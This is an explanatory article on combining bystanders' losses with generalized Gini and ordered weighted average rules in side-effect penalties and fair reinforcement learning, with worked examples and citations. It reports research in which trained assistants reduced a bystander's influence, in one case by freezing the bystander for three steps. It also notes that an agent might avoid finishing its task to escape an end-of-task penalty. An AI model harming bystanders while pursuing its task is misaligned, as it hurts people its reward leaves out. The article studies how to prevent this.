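# Rank-weighted aggregation of harms: generalized Gini and ordered weighted averages in side-effect penalties and fair reinforcement learning

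## Penalties for harming bystanders, and why a sum ignores who is harmed

Rank-weighted aggregation combines many people's losses into one number. It sorts the losses from largest to smallest, multiplies each by a weight that decreases down the list, and adds the results, so the largest loss counts most. Economists use such rules, known as the generalized Gini family, to score unequal distributions of income. The rules matter for artificial intelligence because an agent can harm bystanders while doing its task. A bystander is anyone whose welfare the agent can change but whose interests its task reward omits. To penalise the agent for this harm, a designer has to combine the bystanders' losses into one number.

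The obvious way to combine bystanders' losses into a penalty is to add them up, but a sum penalizes the agent equally whether one person loses ten units or ten people lose one each. Rank weighting is one way to fix this. The main alternative applies a curved function to each person's loss before adding, so that doubling a loss more than doubles its contribution to the penalty.

### How a learning agent comes to harm people

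In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. At each step it takes an action in its current state (a full description of its surroundings), moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a number computed from a formula the designer wrote beforehand. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state. The return is the sum of all rewards from a given step on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor, γ. Actions can have uncertain results, so the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. A value function V gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Value functions can also measure how well off someone else is, since a state in which a person can still easily do what they set out to do has a high value for that person.

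An agent has no incentive to avoid harm that its reward leaves out. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) built a small simulated kitchen where an agent loses one point for every action, so the shortest route to a meal scores highest. An agent making salad left the fridge open because closing it takes one more step. The remaining ingredients spoiled, and the next cook could not make anything. Researchers call this a side effect, and a side-effect penalty is a term in the reward that discourages it.

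Early methods took the task reward and subtracted β times the distance between the present state and a baseline state, where β set the severity of the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out that the starting state is a poor baseline, because the agent is then penalized for changes it did not cause. Its penalty instead compares each action with doing nothing at the same step, so that inaction incurs no penalty and the agent is not penalized repeatedly for one act. In what follows, a loss is the amount by which a person's welfare falls below a stated baseline, or zero if it does not fall below it.

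Those early penalties usually defined distance in terms of the agent's own abilities, such as which states it could still reach. That works badly when other people differ from the agent. In another kitchen scenario, the agent cooks with peanuts and the next cook has an allergy. An agent whose reward depended on its own future abilities wiped the kitchen down, which takes one step and would have been enough for its own use, but the allergic cook still could not use the kitchen. Only the agent whose reward included the other cook's prospects took the two steps needed to disinfect it.

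An assistant can harm bystanders without any ill intent, and this is common, at least in simulation. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user on a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes and one bystander. They measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant moved at random. The bystander had less influence with the trained assistant in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's powers and training objective. The 96% figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time.

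As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried an equally weighted sum of the user's influence and the bystander's. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the sum raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user lost a significant amount of reward. These grids held only one bystander, so the only trade-off was between bystander and user. With several bystanders, there are also trade-offs among them, and a sum ignores which of them is harmed.

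### The considerate reward

Alamdari and colleagues write the welfare of others directly into the agent's reward. One agent learns and finishes its task; then the others act in whatever state it has left behind, each following a fixed policy. (When several agents learn at once, every change in one agent's policy shifts the conditions that the others face, a complication that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes and that fixed policies avoid.) Until the last step the agent receives

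reward = a1 × task reward

and at the last step, on reaching a final state x, it receives

reward = a1 × task reward + γ × a2 × F(x).

F(x) summarizes the returns that the others can expect from x onward, and a1 and a2 are the caring coefficients. If a1 = 1 and a2 = 0, the agent has its original reward and ignores everyone else. If a1 = 0, its own task has no weight.

To compute F the designer supplies a finite set of possible value functions, each with a probability P(V). They can belong to different people, or stand for different guesses about one person. The 2022 paper sets out three choices of F and mentions one more, which the preprint, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), also titled *Be Considerate*, writes out in full:

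- Expected return: the average of V(x) over all the value functions, weighted by their probabilities.
- Worst case: the lowest V(x) among the value functions with a probability above zero.
- Negative change only: the same average as in expected return, except that each V(x) counts for no more than its value in the starting state.
- Worst-off agent: the expected return of whichever agent comes out lowest.

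Expected return lets gains offset losses. If one person loses 10 and four others gain 2.5 each, the average is unchanged and the agent is not penalized. Counting only negative changes excludes the four gains and keeps the loss of 10. This is closer to what most people mean by a penalty for harm, though it is still an average.

The worst case and the worst-off agent seem similar but can differ. If the value functions are three guesses about what one person wants, the worst case is the most pessimistic guess and involves no comparison of welfare between people. The worst-off version averages over the guesses for each agent and then compares agents. In the preprint's formula, each agent's return is multiplied by that agent's caring coefficient before the minimum is taken. When returns are negative, as in grids where the agent loses a point at every step, a larger coefficient makes an agent more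 likely to be the one that counts. When returns are positive, it makes the agent less likely to count, which is presumably the opposite of what a designer would want from "caring more".

An experiment in the preprint shows how the coefficients work. Two agents need the same key to build a box, and they act at the same time, so the second agent's reward counts at every step and not only at the end. When a2, the coefficient on that reward, is near zero, the learning agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123. Returning the key lowers the learner's score by 1 point and raises the other's by 90, so the learner starts returning it once a2 passes 1/90, or about 0.011. Above a2 = 1, the learner also lets the other agent go first, which lowers its own score from −25 to −33 and raises the other's from −33 to −25. A small a2 therefore prevents nearly all of the damage here.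 Raising it further only affects which agent takes an 8-point loss, and the sum can't settle that because it is −58 either way.

Because the scheme applies its penalty only at the end, the agent may have a reason never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that under expected return this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step of the task has a negative reward and some policy is sure to finish, but the risk remains outside those conditions. They also leave open where a realistic set of value functions would come from. People's returns may also be on different scales, so that a loss of 10 for one person is not equivalent to a loss of 10 for another. Summing or sorting losses makes sense only if they are comparable.

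### Five bystanders and two plans

Suppose an agent can finish its task in two ways that earn the same task reward. Five bystanders start out equally well off. Plan A gives them losses of (10, 0, 0, 0, 0), so one person is badly hurt and the rest lose nothing. Plan B gives them losses of (s, s, s, s, s), the same loss s for everyone.

If each bystander is represented by one value function with probability 1/5, expected return falls by 2 under plan A and by s under plan B. Counting only negative changes from the starting state gives the same figures, because nobody gains. Since the number of people is fixed, this average ranks plans in the same order as the sum. The worst-case and worst-off-agent versions (with equal coefficients) depend only on the largest loss, which is 10 under A and s under B. Judging an outcome only by its worst-off person is called the maximin rule.

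| s | Total loss, A and B | Better plan by the sum | Better plan by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 5 | B | B |
| 2 | 10 and 10 | tie | B |
| 3 | 10 and 15 | A | B |
| 9 | 10 and 45 | A | B |
| 10 | 10 and 50 | A | tie |

At s = 2, the sum is the same whether one person loses 10 units or five people lose 2 each. At s = 3, the sum is lower if the harm is concentrated on one person. Maximin spreads the harm even at s = 9, where the total loss is 45 units instead of 10, because the worst individual loss is 9 instead of 10.

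Raising the caring coefficient a2 does not help, because it multiplies the penalties for both plans by the same factor and so does not change their order. An agent with a2 = 1000 is much more reluctant to harm anyone for the sake of its task, but it still picks plan A at s = 3.

Giving each bystander a separate caring coefficient, which Alamdari and colleagues also allow, does not solve this either. Tripling the first bystander's coefficient raises the penalty for plan A. But the penalty for a plan with losses of (0, 10, 0, 0, 0) stays the same, and the designer seldom knows in advance who the victim will be. The extra weight has to go to whoever ends up with the largest loss. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggest a similar approach, with larger coefficients for agents with lower expected returns,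 and name the generalized Gini function as a model.

The best-known defence of the sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose argument Marc Fleurbaey reviews in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. In this argument, someone chooses a plan with an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people it affects. For them, plan A is a one-in-five chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 2, and plan B is a certain loss of s. If they go by expected loss, they take plan A whenever s is above 2, as the sum recommends. The argument's weak point is that it assumes the chooser is neutral about risk. A cautious person might accept a certain loss of 3 to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing 10, and as Fleurbaey notes, an extremely risk-averse chooser ends up very close to maximin.

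### What a fair rule has to satisfy

A welfare function turns a list of individual welfare levels into one score for the group. Three requirements recur in the literature on fair reinforcement learning, and they narrow the choice between plans A and B but don't settle it.

The Pareto principle holds that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Impartiality means that swapping people's positions leaves the score unchanged, so the harms (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0, 0, 0) are equally bad. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states this condition by treating permutations of a list of utilities as equivalent. The Pigou-Dalton principle, which *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states for payoffs, holds that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement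 if it doesn't reverse their order. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes all three conditions in its definition of a fair solution.

The sum passes the first two tests but fails the last. If we start from plan A and each of the four unharmed people in turn takes over 2 units of the victim's loss, that loss falls from 10 to 8, 6, 4 and finally 2, without ever dropping below anyone else's. The result is plan B at s = 2. Each step is an improvement by the Pigou-Dalton principle, so B must be strictly better than A at s = 2, but the sum is the same for both plans.

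Maximin can violate the Pareto principle. At s = 10 it is indifferent between the plans, although plan A spares four people a loss of 10 and leaves the fifth no worse off than plan B does. Leximin fixes this by breaking ties. When two outcomes are equally bad for the worst-off person, it compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on, so at s = 10 it chooses plan A. In Fleurbaey's example, maximin ranks the welfare lists (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6) equally, while leximin ranks each list above the one before it.

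Leximin satisfies all three principles, yet at s = 9.9 it still accepts a total loss of 49.5 to spare one person a tenth of a unit. Any rule that meets the principles ranks B above A at s = 2 and A above B at s = 10, but the principles don't determine where between those values the ranking switches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists have constructed a continuum of welfare functions between the sum and maximin. Rank weights and curved transforms are two ways of choosing a function from this continuum, and they can favor different plans when several people have unequal losses.

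## How rank weights turn a list of losses into one number

A rank-weighted penalty combines the losses of n bystanders as follows:

1. Sort the losses from largest to smallest. Write L₁ for the largest, L₂ for the next, and so on down to Lₙ.
2. Multiply L₁ by a weight w₁, L₂ by w₂, and so on.
3. Add the products.

penalty = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Before the losses are known, the designer chooses weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0 that sum to one. Each weight applies to a position in the sorted list of losses, so a person's weight depends on where their loss ranks.

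Plan A again has losses of (10, 0, 0, 0, 0), and plan B, at s = 3, has losses of (3, 3, 3, 3, 3). The Gini weights, a common choice, are (9, 7, 5, 3, 1)/25 for five people. Under plan A only the first product is above zero, so the penalty is 9/25 × 10 = 3.6. Under plan B the penalty is (27 + 21 + 15 + 9 + 3)/25 = 3. An agent that minimizes this penalty chooses plan B, whereas one that minimizes the sum of the losses chooses plan A.

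Plan B's penalty equals the common loss of 3 because the weights sum to one. For any list of losses, the penalty lies between the average loss and the largest loss. It is therefore on the same scale as the average in the considerate reward, so the caring coefficient keeps roughly its old meaning. Some papers scale the weights differently. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, apply the rule to recommender systems and set w₁ = 1. For the Gini weights, that would multiply every penalty by 25/9. The plans would still rank the same by penalty, but the agent would give up more of its task reward to spare bystanders.

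Doubling every loss doubles the penalty, and adding the same amount to every loss adds that amount to the penalty. A bound in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) implies that the penalty is off by no more than the largest error in any estimated loss.

### The same formula in welfare economics

Economists normally write this rule for welfare levels, which they want to be high. The generalized Gini welfare function (GGF) sorts welfare levels from lowest to highest, multiplies them by falling weights and adds. If we write each bystander's welfare as minus their loss, the largest loss becomes the lowest welfare level. Both versions then put people in the same order, and each product only changes its sign:

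GGF(minus the losses) = −penalty

Plan A scores −3.6 and plan B −3, so maximizing the GGF picks the same plan as minimizing the penalty. Results about the GGF also apply to the penalty once the signs are reversed, so a proof that the GGF is concave also shows that the penalty is convex. This equivalence assumes that everyone starts with the same level of welfare. Otherwise, the person with the largest loss may not be the worst off, and the designer has to decide whether to sort people by loss or by welfare.

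The GGF comes from research on income inequality. *Generalized gini inequality indices* (Weymark, 1981) introduced it, a year after *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality* (Donaldson and Weymark, 1980) presented a narrower family. *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* (Yager, 1988) reached the same formula from a different problem, scoring an option against several criteria. An option's score is its lowest mark if it has to meet all the criteria, and its highest if meeting one is enough. Yager's ordered weighted average (OWA) covers these two cases and everything in between. *Ordered Weighted Averaging Operators 1988–2014* (Emrouznejad and Marra) uses citations to trace the large literature that followed.

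Bortot, Marques Pereira and Nguyen explain in *Welfare functions and inequality indices in the binomial decomposition of OWA functions* that Weymark's functions are the ordered weighted averages that satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle, at least in the weak sense that a transfer to someone worse off never lowers the score. Papers on fair reinforcement learning now use both names. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the GGF as a special case of the OWA, and *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the GGF as the canonical fair welfare function.

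The names are not interchangeable, though, because the weights of an OWA can run in any order. The weights (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) give the median loss, which is zero under plan A, so an agent could ruin one or two people out of five without any penalty. Rising weights are worse because they give the agent a strong incentive to put all the harm on one person. With (1, 3, 5, 7, 9)/25, plan A has a penalty of 0.4, while plan B still has 3.

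Sorting in the wrong order is another easy mistake. Yager sorts from largest to smallest and Weymark from smallest to largest. Yager's order is right for losses with falling weights, but the same code applied to welfare levels gives the heaviest weight to the person who is best off.

### Other ways to write the penalty

There are 120 ways to assign five weights to five people, and each gives an ordinary weighted sum of the losses. The rank-weighted penalty is the largest of these sums. Suppose a person who loses 2 has the weight 9/25 and a person who loses 6 has the weight 7/25. Swapping their weights adds (9 − 7)/25 × (6 − 2) = 0.32 to the sum. Such a swap raises the sum whenever a larger loss has a smaller weight, so the sum is largest when the weights are in the same order as the losses.

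The largest weight therefore always ends up on the largest loss, which separate caring coefficients could not ensure.

*Multi-objective Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017) uses the maximum to show that the penalty is convex and piecewise linear. Each of the 120 sums is linear in the losses, and the graph of a maximum of linear functions is made of flat pieces that bend upwards where they meet. Convexity means that a weighted average of two lists of losses never has a higher penalty than the same weighted average of their penalties. For example, (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0, 0, 0) each have a Gini-weighted penalty of 3.6. Their average, (5, 5, 0, 0, 0), has a penalty of 3.2.

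**As a sum of running totals.** Write Tₖ for the total of the k largest losses. Then

penalty = (w₁ − w₂)T₁ + (w₂ − w₃)T₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Tₙ₋₁ + wₙTₙ

The largest loss is part of every total, and the coefficients of all the totals add up to w₁. The next largest loss is missing only from T₁, so its coefficients add up to w₂, and so on down the list. For the Gini weights the coefficients are (2, 2, 2, 2, 1)/25. Plan A has running totals of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 10, which gives 90/25 = 3.6. Plan B has 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, which gives 75/25 = 3. (Busa-Fekete and colleagues print this formula with totals of the smallest components. That is correct for welfare, but for losses it would give plan A a penalty of 0.4.)

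The running totals of a sorted list, which economists plot for incomes as the Lorenz curve, show whether a comparison between two plans depends on the weights. If every running total is at least as low under one plan as under the other, that plan is no worse under any falling weights, because none of the coefficients on the running totals is negative. At s = 2, plan B's totals are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and none of them exceeds plan A's. At s = 3, plan B has lower totals for the worst one, two and three people but higher totals for the worst four and five, so the choice depends on the weights.

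Economists call the comparison of running totals Lorenz dominance. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) cites a theorem that it is the smallest transitive ordering compatible with both the Pareto and the Pigou-Dalton principles. Anyone who accepts those two principles therefore has to accept its rankings, and the weights only matter where the totals cross. But the paper also constructs a planning problem in which the number of policies that no other policy dominates grows exponentially with the number of states, so Lorenz dominance can leave many policies unranked against each other.

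Do and Usunier show that a policy that is optimal under strictly falling weights is never dominated. They also show the converse for recommender systems that can randomize their rankings, where every undominated policy is optimal for some choice of falling weights. In general, the one-parameter power functions that earlier work applied to each user's utility can't produce all of these policies.

A running total Tₖ can also be computed without sorting. It is the lowest value, over all thresholds r, of k × r plus the sum of the amounts by which losses exceed r. For losses of (6, 3, 1, 0, 0) and k = 2, a threshold of 3 gives 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, the sum of the two largest losses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use this to turn the penalty into a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

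If bystanders' losses fall in the same order under every plan, each person has a fixed coefficient and the rank-weighted total is an ordinary weighted sum. Two people exchange coefficients only when they swap places in that order. Giving named people permanent coefficients, regardless of rank, violates impartiality. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) excludes such coefficients from its class of fairness measures for this reason, using a platform's important customers as the example.

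The penalty has a kink wherever two losses are equal. In plan B, where everyone loses 3, raising any one person's loss by a unit makes it the largest and adds 9/25 = 0.36 to the penalty. Lowering any one person's loss by a unit makes it the smallest and reduces the penalty by only 1/25 = 0.04. An agent that has spread a harm evenly therefore has a strong incentive not to increase any one person's loss, but little incentive to reduce it.

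### Why the weights have to fall

The Pigou-Dalton principle, applied to losses, favors shifting part of a larger loss to someone with a smaller loss. Suppose Ann loses a, Ben loses a smaller amount b, and the agent shifts e of Ann's loss to Ben, where e is at most a − b.

No running total can rise as a result. Take any group of k people and add up their losses after the shift:

- If the group includes both Ann and Ben, or neither, its total is unchanged.
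- If it includes only Ann, its total has fallen by e.
- If it includes only Ben, his loss is now b + e, which is at most a. The group's total is therefore no higher than it would have been before the shift with Ann in Ben's place.

No group of k people had a total above Tₖ before the shift, so no group has a total above Tₖ after it. The penalty is a weighted sum of the running totals, with coefficients that are zero or positive, so it can't rise either. If the weights are strictly decreasing and e is less than a − b, at least one running total with a positive coefficient falls, so the penalty falls too.

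The weights have to fall from the largest loss to the smallest if evening out the losses is to lower the penalty. If w₂ were larger than w₁, shifting a small amount from the largest loss to the next largest would raise the penalty. Bortot and colleagues state the general result for an ordered weighted average of welfare levels. A transfer that narrows the gap between a better-off person and a worse-off one never lowers the average if and only if the weights never rise from the worst off to the best off, and it always raises the average if and only if the weights strictly fall. Papers often call the first property Schur-concavity, or Schur-convexity when the numbers are losses.

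The Pareto principle also requires the last weight to be above zero. Otherwise a small extra loss for the least harmed person could leave the penalty unchanged.

The size of the improvement depends on the two people's ranks, not on the gap between their losses. With Gini weights, shifting one unit from the largest loss to the next largest lowers the penalty by 2/25 = 0.08 whether the losses were 10 and 0 or 10 and 8, as long as their order doesn't change. With a curved transform, the same shift would lower the penalty more when the gap is wide.

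### Choosing the weights

The table applies five sets of weights to the same total loss of 10, borne either by one person or equally by two.

| Weights | Values for five people | Losses of (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Losses of (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gini | (9, 7, 5, 3, 1)/25 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Worst two of five | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/2 | 5 | 5 |
| Halving | (16, 8, 4, 2, 1)/31 | 5.16 | 3.87 |
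| Largest only | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 5 |

Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the largest loss gives maximin. *Approximating multiobjective combinatorial optimization problems with the OWA criterion* (2018) treats these as the two extremes of weights that fall from the largest cost to the smallest. Plan B's penalty is always s, so the column for (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) also gives the value of s at which plans A and B tie.

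**Gini weights.** With n people, the k-th largest loss has the weight (2(n − k) + 1)/n². This is the probability that it is the larger loss when we draw two people at random with replacement. Of the n² ordered pairs, the k-th person has the larger loss in the 2(n − k) pairs with someone further down the list, and in the one pair where they are drawn twice. The Gini-weighted penalty is therefore the expected value of the larger of two random losses. Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, would face this expected loss if they had to draw twice and take the worse result.

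The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. It follows that

penalty = average loss × (1 + G)

where G is the Gini index, defined as the average gap between two random draws divided by twice the average loss. Under plan A the two draws differ by 10 in 8 cases out of 25, so the average gap is 3.2. Dividing by 2 × 2 gives G = 0.8, and the penalty is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. In graphical terms, G is twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the straight line that the curve would follow if everyone lost the same. For welfare levels the sign changes, and the GGF with these weights is the average multiplied by (1 − G). *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* lists this version among its fairness measures.

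The average loss has to stay in the formula. G is zero if all five people lose 10, so an agent that minimized G alone would prefer that outcome to plan A. Do and Usunier likewise point out that minimizing the Gini index of utilities by itself can make people worse off without benefiting anyone.

Because G is always below one, the Gini-weighted penalty is less than twice the average loss. In a large group, it can therefore be small even when one person loses a lot. If one person among 100 loses 10 and nobody else loses anything, the average loss is 0.1 and the Gini-weighted penalty is 0.199.

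Drawing more than two people puts more weight on the largest losses. With three draws, the expected largest loss has the weights (61, 37, 19, 7, 1)/125, which give plan A a penalty of 4.88. One draw gives the average, and the rule approaches maximin as the number of draws grows. Economists call these rules extended Gini functions.

With **halving weights**, each weight is half the one before it, so the k-th of n weights is 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ/(2ⁿ − 1). The largest weight stays slightly above one half however many people there are, and the single victim among 100 bystanders now produces a penalty of about 5. With five people, the weights are in the ratio 16 : 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, and 16 is one more than the sum of the other four numbers. As long as the order stays the same, saving the worst-hit person one unit is therefore worth slightly more than saving everyone else one unit each. *LEMUR* (2026) trains an agent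 on the preferences of several teachers who want different things. It uses halving weights to report how well the result serves the teachers as a group, but doesn't train on that score.

**The mean of the worst fraction** is the average loss among the worst-hit people, ignoring everyone else. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) studies it for assigning people to treatments or training programs, where α is the fraction of the population that counts. In finance, the same quantity is a measure of risk called expected shortfall. If the fraction doesn't correspond to a whole number of people, the last person counts in part. For example, the worst 30% of five people is one and a half people, so the weights are (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0).

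The fraction is easy to explain to people outside the field, but the rule satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle only weakly. As Fan and colleagues point out, a transfer changes the result only if it crosses the cut-off. The worst-two row of the table therefore shows 5 in both columns, although one person bears the whole loss in one column and two people share it in the other.

Do and Usunier fix part of this by mixing the worst fraction of losses with the total, which gives everyone some weight. Mixing the worst two losses and the total in equal parts gives weights of (2, 2, 1, 1, 1)/7. Plan A's penalty is then 2.86, below plan B's 3, so concentrating the harm can still give the lower penalty even when the worst off get more weight.

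A weighted sum with any set of falling weights is a mixture of worst-fraction means, since each running total Tₖ is k times the mean of the k largest losses. For five people, the Gini weights put 8% on the largest loss, 16% on the mean of the worst two, 24% on the mean of the worst three, 32% on the mean of the worst four and 20% on the overall mean. A designer who finds rank weights hard to interpret could choose these percentages instead.

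Fan and colleagues also tested the choice of fraction on data from the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, a US experiment on job training. Policies aimed at the worst-off 25% or 30% also did well on other welfare measures. Policies aimed at the worst-off 80% or at the overall average could leave the bottom quarter much worse off. These results concern earnings and may not apply to harms that an agent causes.

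If the first weight is close to one and the others are tiny and equal, the rule is maximin with ties broken by the total. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* calls this regularized maximin. It differs from leximin, which breaks ties by the next largest loss. For example, losses of (10, 9, 0, 0, 0) rank better than (10, 5, 5, 0, 0) under regularized maximin, because they total 19 rather than 20, but worse under leximin, because their second-largest loss is 9 rather than 5.

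To approach leximin, the designer makes each weight many times larger than the next. With a ratio of 10, the first weight is about 0.9, and the agent prefers plan B as long as s is below about 9. The agent needs a ratio of about 100 to prefer plan B at s = 9.9, as it would under leximin. No fixed set of weights matches leximin in every case. If the first weight is below one, the agent still takes plan A for some values of s just under 10. If the first weight is exactly one, the rule is plain maximin and can't break ties.

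## What is ranked: the size of the loss or the welfare left behind

Suppose an agent's plan lowers bystander X's welfare from 100 to 90 and bystander Y's from 10 to 4. X loses more (10 units against 6), but Y ends up with less (4 against 90). A rule that sorts losses puts the larger weight on X, and a rule that sorts welfare levels puts it on Y. This difference didn't show under plans A and B because everyone there started equally well off.

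With two people, the Gini weights are 3/4 and 1/4. Ranking by loss puts the larger weight on X's loss of 10, so the penalty is 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 6 = 9. Ranking by welfare puts the larger weight on Y's loss of 6, because Y is worse off, so the plan lowers the GGF by 3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 10 = 7, from 32.5 to 25.5. If the agent could spare either X two units of loss or Y one unit, it would spare X under the loss ranking (a gain of 1.5 against 0.25) and Y under the welfare ranking (0.75 against 0.5).

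Ranking people by their losses treats harm as a complaint against the agent. The person from whom the agent took most has the strongest complaint, however much they had before. Ranking people by the welfare they have left gives priority to the worst off, whether or not the agent contributed to their position.

Research on fair reinforcement learning mostly ranks welfare levels rather than losses. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* both apply the GGF to expected returns without subtracting a baseline. This suits a system meant to serve the people whose welfare is ranked. In a side-effect penalty, the same formula gives the agent a reason to improve bystanders' welfare, as well as to avoid harming them.

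Rank weights let a designer switch between welfare and losses by reversing signs. Power means, another family of aggregation rules, don't allow this because they require nonnegative numbers. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) shows that, apart from the sum and maximin, no fair welfare measure in this family is equivalent to any fair measure of harm.

### Helping people or only not harming them

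Suppose the agent can take 10 units from X and pass 5 of them on to Y, wasting the rest. X ends up with 90 and Y with 15. The GGF rises from 32.5 to 33.75, so an agent that ranks welfare levels makes the transfer even though total welfare falls by 5. With these weights, the GGF rises whenever more than a third of what the agent takes from X reaches Y. If the rule instead ranks losses and treats gains as zero loss, Y's gain doesn't count and X's loss adds a penalty of 7.5, so the agent leaves both people alone.

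*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a much starker transfer. Billy, who is healthy, walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each gets a different organ. Killing him would save all five. If survival is 1 and death is 0, the sorted welfare levels are (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) if the hospital kills him and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) if it doesn't. Killing him is therefore the better outcome under any set of positive rank weights and under leximin. The paper avoids this result by measuring harm against each person's default level of welfare. If the default is that everyone's current state of health continues, killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms nobody.

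In the considerate reward, the negative-change version of F likewise caps each person's welfare at its starting value. It then averages the capped values, so it doesn't matter who was badly off to begin with. Alamdari and colleagues note that the expected-return and worst-case versions, by contrast, can also encourage the agent to help.

A designer can combine this cap with rank weights by capping each person's welfare at its baseline and then sorting the capped levels. Under the plan that lowers X's welfare by 10 units and Y's by 6, Y still has the larger weight. Under the transfer, Y's welfare counts as 10 instead of 15, and the score falls from 32.5 to 30. The agent then gives priority to the badly off when it has to harm someone, but gains nothing by taking from X to benefit Y.

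Multiplying each person's loss by a weight that depends on their final welfare rank would be simpler than sorting capped levels, but unlike sorting, it can make the penalty jump when two people swap ranks. Suppose X loses 10 units, Y loses 6 and both end up with about 5. The penalty is about 7 if X ends up slightly better off than Y, and about 9 if X ends up slightly worse off.

### Three places for a doll

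Alamdari and colleagues illustrate three versions of F with a doll on a grid. Each agent wants to play with the doll and leave it somewhere for the next, and loses a point for every step. The learning agent weights its own reward by 1 and F by 10. When F uses expected return, the agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. When F uses the worst case, it minimizes the distance for whoever is furthest away. When F counts only negative changes, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one of the agents.

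A corridor shows the same pattern with numbers. Five agents will enter later, at squares 0, 1, 2, 8 and 12, and the doll starts at square 10. If we ignore the learner's own steps, the rules lead it to leave the doll in these places:

| Rule | Square | Steps for the five agents | Total | Longest walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 2 | 2, 1, 0, 6, 10 | 19 | 10 |
| Gini weights on returns | 5 | 5, 4, 3, 3, 7 | 22 | 7 |
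| Worst case | 6 | 6, 5, 4, 2, 6 | 23 | 6 |
| Negative change only | 10 | 10, 9, 8, 2, 2 | 31 | 10 |

Gini weights on returns lead to a compromise between the average and the worst case. Gini weights on losses would leave the doll at square 10, because moving it to any other square would make someone's walk longer than it was at the start. Weights on losses matter only when the agent has to harm someone or would have to sacrifice a lot to avoid it.

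Moving the doll from square 10 to square 2 would save three agents 8 steps each and add 4 and 8 steps for the other two, a net saving of 12 steps for the group. A designer who clips losses at zero gives up that saving and has the agent leave the doll alone so that it doesn't make anyone worse off.

### The baseline decides who has lost

Sorting losses requires a baseline, unlike sorting welfare levels, and changing the baseline can reverse the order. Suppose X's welfare falls from 100 to 90 after the agent acts, while Y's falls by 6. X has the larger loss relative to the starting state. But if the agent had not acted, a storm would have lowered X's welfare to 92 and left Y's unchanged. Relative to that outcome, X loses only 2, so Y's loss of 6 gets the larger weight.

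Alamdari and colleagues use the starting state because it is one of the simplest baselines. They leave to future work two others from earlier research on side effects: the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the start, and the one that would exist if it did nothing at the current step. The choice of baseline can change which action gets the lower penalty. In the hospital example, a starting-state baseline would count the five patients as alive and their deaths as five losses, so killing Billy would have the lower penalty under any falling weights. With a do-nothing baseline, the five patients would already be counted as dead, so only Billy could be made worse off.

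Inaction is a poor baseline when people rely on the agent to act. Beckers and colleagues make this point against an earlier definition of harm by Richens, Beard and Thompson. For example, a disease might kill half of untreated patients, while a treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Half of the patients the treatment kills would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of patients compared with no treatment. Withholding it harms nobody by this measure, but 50% of patients die instead of 20%. Richens and colleagues limit this problem by having the agent maximize expected utility minus a multiple of harm. If survival is worth 1, their agent withholds the treatment only when that multiple is above 3.

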